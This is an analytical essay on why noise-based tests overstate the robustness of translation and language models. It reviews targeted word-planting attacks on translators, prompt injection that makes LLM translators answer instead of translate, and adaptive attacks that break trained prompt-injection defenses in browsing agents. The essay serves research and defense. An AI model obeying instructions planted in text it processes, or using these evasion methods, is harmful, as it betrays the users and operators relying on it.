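1. Under random edits, the defended model translates almost as well as it translates clean text.
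2. Its translation therefore stays almost right under every edit of that size.
3. A targeted attack is an edit of that size.
4. The attacker therefore seldom gets the chosen word.

The noise tests do show good average quality for some defenses, but an average says little about the worst edit. Let d(x′) be the number of BLEU points that the model loses on the altered sentence x′, and N the number of edits the attacker may make. A noise test estimates the average loss,

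A = (1/N) Σ d(x′)

If N possible edits lower a translation's score by A points on average, and none raises it, then at most N · A / t of them can lower it by t points or more. With a million possible edits and an average loss of one point, up to 40,000 edits could each lower the score by 25 points, and an attacker needs only one of them.

An almost correct translation can still be the one the attacker wanted. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the translation says the policeman arrests the protesters instead of helping them, and this error lowers the score by exactly 25 points.

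The attacker's edits can differ from the noise used in testing. Two of Ebrahimi and colleagues' models did equally well on random character edits but very differently on edits chosen using gradients. Michel and colleagues found that training on word substitutions did not protect against letter swaps.

### Fifty working edits in a million

Suppose that 50 of a million allowed edits put the chosen word in the translation. A tester who tries 1,000 edits at random finds at least one of the 50 with a probability of

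1 − (1 − 0.00005)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 4.9%

So 19 out of 20 such tests would find no successful attack. The problem would not show up in BLEU either. If each of the 50 edits lowers the score by 25 points, the average falls by about a thousandth of a point.

If a defense removes 45 of the 50 working edits, an attacker who can try all million edits still finds the other five. An attacker with the model's gradients can save most of that work by ranking the edits first. If each of the five has an independent 50% chance of ranking in the top 1,000, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

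| Edits tried | Chance of success with 50 working edits | With 5 working edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 at random | 39% | 4.9% |
| The top 1,000 by gradient | almost 100% | 97% |
| All million | 100% | 100% |

If a defense removes 90% of the perturbations that would produce the attacker's target output, the success of 1,000 random tries also falls by 90%. An attacker who uses gradients to rank candidate perturbations is hardly affected, unless the defense also makes that ranking less accurate.

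Experiments by Wu and colleagues show a similar gap on a real model. They randomly replaced 30% of the words in 1,418 English news sentences, and in three runs a chosen word never appeared in the Chinese translations. *Seq2Sick*, which uses gradients to target the chosen word, reportedly succeeded on 59% of the same sentences. Correcting for invalid successes lowers the rate to about 33%. The model was an ordinary transformer with no defense, yet a test with random replacements would have suggested it was safe from planted words.

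### What a proof would cover

A proven bound on the worst case would make the inference valid within the perturbation budget. Suppose someone proves that the loss L(x′, y) on the correct translation y stays below log 2, about 0.69, for every x′ that the attacker can reach. Then y always has a probability above one half. So does each of its words, given the words before it, and greedy decoding must write y. No attacker can get anything else within that budget, whatever the goal. (Under sampling, other outputs could still appear up to half the time.)

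A proven minimum BLEU score would not be enough, as the example of the policeman shows.

None of the translation defenses, from white-box character training to AdvAug, comes with such a proof, and checking every possible edit is impractical. With a vocabulary of 40,000 words, there are about 7.7 quadrillion ways to replace three words of a ten-word sentence, and trying them all at a million translations per second would take over 240 years.

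A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than a proof, because it may have missed edits that work, as He and Glass's trigger search sometimes did. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues write in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Such a failure is stronger evidence for the defense if the testers tried hard to break it.

Even a proof of robustness within a perturbation budget would not cover every attack. Such a budget includes only inputs close to a normal sentence, but the triggers of He and Glass can be any input, and the malicious nonsense of Wallace and colleagues does not start from a meaningful sentence. For example, a bound on three-word edits to ordinary German would not apply to gibberish that the model translates as a threat.

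### What a longer search costs

The best argument for noise-tested defenses is that real attackers have limited time and money. In the invented example, the defense lowers the chance of success from 39% to about 5% for an attacker who can submit only 10,000 random edits to a translation service. If training on noise removes some of the weaknesses, it could stop a weak or black-box attacker without stopping a strong one.

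Some evidence comes from models that score texts instead of writing them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies retrievers and rerankers, which rank passages for a search query, and reward models, which rate a chatbot's replies. An attack succeeds if it lifts an irrelevant passage to the top of the ranking, or a bad reply above a good one. This makes success easy to check, unlike in translation.

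The researchers trained each kind of model on simple edits, such as typos and dropped, doubled or swapped words. They then attacked it with gradient-guided word swaps, in a search of up to 512 steps with up to 256 candidates tested at each. The averages count a failed search as 512 steps. The table also shows a different attack, which raises a good text's score by inserting an unrelated sentence.

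| Model | Training | Success of gradient attack (%) | Average steps | Success of inserted sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | ordinary | 100 | 16 | 31.2 |
| Retriever | simple edits | 100 | 20 | 29.5 |
| Reranker | ordinary | 97.9 | 62 | 21.1 |
| Reranker | simple edits | 95.2 | 106 | 23.0 |
| Reward model | ordinary | 95.3 | 94 | 2.3 |
| Reward model | simple edits | 88.0 | 176 | 1.8 |

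Training on simple edits made the gradient attack 25 to 88% longer, but most attacks still succeeded. With a limit of, say, 50 steps, the trained models would have looked much safer than they were, and Tamber and colleagues warn that small attack budgets make models seem misleadingly robust. Training on simple edits also did little against inserted sentences, but training on inserted sentences cut that attack's success on the reranker from 21.1% to 0.2%.

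Whether extra computing time matters depends on how fast the attack was to begin with. The keyword attack of Sadrizadeh and colleagues took 8.2 seconds per sentence on one GPU to insert the French word for "war" into a translation. A defense that made the search ten times longer would raise that to 82 seconds. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense should not count as secure on computational grounds if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

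That standard is right for a system that a determined attacker wants to break. But if a translation service limits the queries of each account, a defense that makes an attack take ten times as many queries may still be useful.

### Successes that were correct translations

Attack papers can overstate the danger by counting some correct translations as successes. In *Seq2Sick*, for example, the attack put "dog" into the input, and the model correctly translated it as *Hund*.

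Wu and colleagues used a bilingual dictionary to find such cases for several attacks, including targeted flips. They counted a success as invalid if the attack had added a source word that translates to the planted word, or deleted the source word that translates to the word to be removed. The last column is the reported success rate multiplied by the share of successes that were valid.

| Attack | Goal | Reported success (%) | Invalid share (%) | Corrected success (%) |
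|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seq2Sick* | plant a word | 59.2 | 44.2 | 33 |
| Targeted flips | remove a word | 45.6 | 67.7 | 15 |
| Gradient-guided substitution | remove a word | 84.6 | 60.8 | 33 |
| Random replacement | remove a word | 53.9 | 64.1 | 19 |

After the correction, random replacement removes words slightly more often than targeted flips do, although it changes 30% of the sentence, far more than a flip does. A raw success rate can therefore mean little when the goal is removing words. Random replacement never planted a word, so the corrected 33% success rate for *Seq2Sick* on that goal is a real effect of the search.

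The correction depends on the dictionary, which may lack some translations or list senses that don't fit the sentence. Wu and colleagues' stricter test avoids most invalid cases because the attacker may change only the other words and must make every dictionary translation disappear. The altered sentence should also remain fluent and meaningful.

The test accepts every dictionary translation of a word because a change elsewhere in the sentence can change the word's sense. For example, Chinese uses one word for "working" when it refers to a job and another when it refers to something having an effect, so a switch from one to the other may be correct.

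Under these rules, a new gradient-based attack by Wu and colleagues succeeded on 72.9% of the examples for a transformer and 82.8% for an older recurrent model. Random replacement succeeded on 10.6% and 14.9%, respectively. On a much larger set of nearly 54,000 examples from the web, the attack succeeded on 57.9% for the transformer, and random replacement on 8.2%. The attack therefore still succeeds often after the obvious false successes are removed, and testing with random edits again understates the danger, by a factor of about seven for the transformer.

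The hardest requirement to enforce is that the sentence be fluent and meaningful. Human raters judged only 34% of a sample of the new attack's sentences fully meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless. If only the fully meaningful ones counted, the attack's success rate against the transformer would fall from 72.9% to roughly 25%, though the sample contained only sentences on which all the attacks had succeeded. The 72.9% is also the rate for removing a word, which is easier than planting one because any wrong translation will do.

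### Later attacks on public translation models

The results of Sadrizadeh and colleagues should be discounted similarly. They attacked public translation models from the Marian project and kept the changes small by measuring similarity with a language model's embeddings, which reflect meaning better than the translator's own. The attack inserted the word for "war" in 99% of French translations and 84% of German ones, compared with 87% and 27% for *Seq2Sick*.

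It also worked with unlikely words, succeeding 85.5% of the time for French when the target was the hundredth most likely word at the position where it was easiest to plant. Ebrahimi and colleagues had succeeded less than 5% of the time at that rank, but they required the rest of the translation to stay intact, whereas here the keyword only has to appear somewhere in the output.

The paper does not report checking whether the altered source contained an equivalent of the target word. Its published example also shows that a successful attack can be harmless. The target was *programme*, and the attack changed "bureaucracy" at the end of an English sentence to a misspelled "workforce". The French for "rescue package" then changed from *plan de sauvetage* to *programme de sauvetage*, which is also a good translation. In the same example, *Seq2Sick* put "Programs" into the English sentence.

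A second attack from the same group has a goal closer to what a malicious user might want. In *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) count an attack as successful only if it changes the class of the translation, for example from a negative film review to a positive one. When they changed one word of "unflinchingly bleak and desperate", the French translation described the film as light and moving.

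In one comparison, an ordinary untargeted attack altered the French translations so much that they scored only 51 BLEU against the original translations, but it changed the class of just 9%. The loss of quality is therefore a poor measure of how much an attacker controls the meaning, and a defense that restores quality may not remove that control.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies goals like those of *Seq2Sick* to speech. It alters recordings to steer the output of Seamless, a public speech translator, toward a chosen meaning. Building the attack with more languages made it work better on languages that were not used to build it.

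None of the text attacks provides evidence of how well the defenses work, because Wu and colleagues attacked models they had trained in the ordinary way, and Sadrizadeh's group attacked public models as released.

### Translators that obey the text

Many translation systems are now large language models, which handle typing errors far better than older systems. Peters and Martins found this advantage in GPT-3.5, even though it scored only about one COMET point higher than a conventional English-to-French model on clean text. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so current models are probably even more robust.

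A language model used for translation also follows instructions, so an attacker can put an instruction in the text to be translated, and the model may obey it instead of translating it. This attack, a form of prompt injection, needs no misspellings or odd word choices, so robustness to noise offers no protection. A model that can understand misspelled text may even obey a misspelled instruction.

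Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, tested prompt injection attacks on systems from that year's main translation contest. Their simplest attack added a request before a question, asking the system to answer the question instead of translating it. A correct system translates both the request and the question. GPT-4 classified each output as a translation, an answer or something else.

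| Type of system | Judged answers, plain question | Judged answers, with the request | Judged translations, with the request | Outputs ending in a question mark, with the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 6 | 46 | 48 | 62 |
| Language models trained for translation | 6 | 26 | 65 | 95 |
| Commercial online systems | 7 | 14 | 76 | 94 |
| Other designs | 6 | 22 | 40 | 72 |

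The general language models were the easiest to divert, although they translated plain questions about as well as the online systems (43.7 and 42.9 BLEU). The share of outputs judged to be answers is probably too high for the models trained for translation, because 95% of their outputs ended in a question mark and answers rarely do. The two measures agree better for the general models, and about 40% of their outputs seem to have been answers.

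Training a language model for translation therefore helped but doesn't reliably remove the problem. In February 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong, *prompt injection in google translate reveals base model*, reported that Google Translate sometimes answered a Chinese question instead of translating it when an English instruction followed. The attack worked about half the time for one question, and some readers could not reproduce it. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* attributed the behavior to Google's switch to Gemini models in late 2025. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported that the older "Classic" mode did not have the problem.

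A reader who doesn't know the source language can't tell an answer from a translation. So far, though, these cases show only that a translator can do the wrong task, not how often an attacker could plant one false word in an otherwise faithful translation.

### Trained defenses against adaptive attackers

Prompt injection is now a major security problem for AI agents, which read web pages and messages and then act for a user. Several defenses train the model to ignore planted instructions, much as earlier defenses trained translation models on altered sentences. Developers usually tested these newer defenses on a fixed set of attack texts, which gives about the same kind of evidence as a noise test.

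Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on twelve defenses for language models, three of which rely on training. The attack on StruQ is the closest to targeted attacks on translation, because the attacker tries to make the model write a fixed phrase instead of the correct answer. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded against it every time. MetaSecAlign had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks on agents, but a search adapted to it succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers, which is meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers, failed every time.

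Their explanation is that training on a fixed or weak set of attacks doesn't generalize. They add that in work on images, only training that optimizes the attack inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it used. AdvGen and white-box character training choose their edits inside the loop, but with a single gradient step, so they fall between these two approaches.

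In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller average gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Counting only the most successful attack of each kind against each defense, the average success rate on one small model was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Part of this gap may come from the choice of cases, since they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable.

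Their own defense did much better. It trains the model to reason about whether each action follows from the user's task, using attacks from a simulated attacker rewarded for variety. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.9% and 3.8% on two models. If every attack ran on all 40 cases, that is 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts. An attacker who could try all six would do better than the average, and might have broken up to 7 of the 40 cases on the first model. This is still good evidence that training can help a model resist known kinds of adaptive attacks.

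Fixed tests can also rank systems in the wrong order. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed planted text and then with up to 64 attempts that adapted to the agent's responses. The table shows the attacker's success rate, in percent, against four of the agents.

| Agent's model | Fixed text | Adapted text | Adapted, to change the answer | Adapted, to cause an action |
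|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |

GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5 looked safer than Sonnet 5 on the fixed test, but they were more than twice as easy to break as Sonnet 5 when the attacker adapted. For all four models, changing what the agent told the user was easier than making it change something in an application. This is a bad sign for translation and dialogue, where an attacker only needs to control the words.

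*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides the most detailed evidence on how much searching a targeted attack takes. A team of 16 AI agents looked for text that would make another model take one particular unrelated action, with almost exactly the right details. The agents saw only the target's behavior, and the researchers had switched off all protections outside the target model.

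Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust target, resisted in all 100 scenarios when the attackers were weaker Gemini models with 150 attempts per scenario. It resisted in 87 when the attackers were copies of itself, and in 66 with up to 320 attempts. When one of the weaker attackers could read the target's reasoning, it resisted in 92 scenarios instead of 100.

These figures support the reply that a good defense can stop weak attackers, since three of the four attacking models never succeeded in 150 attempts. The defense was less effective against a more capable attacker, and less effective still when the number of attempts roughly doubled. A tester who used only the weaker attackers would have reported a perfect score for a model that a stronger attacker could break in a third of the scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues recommend combining trained resistance with other layers of defense.
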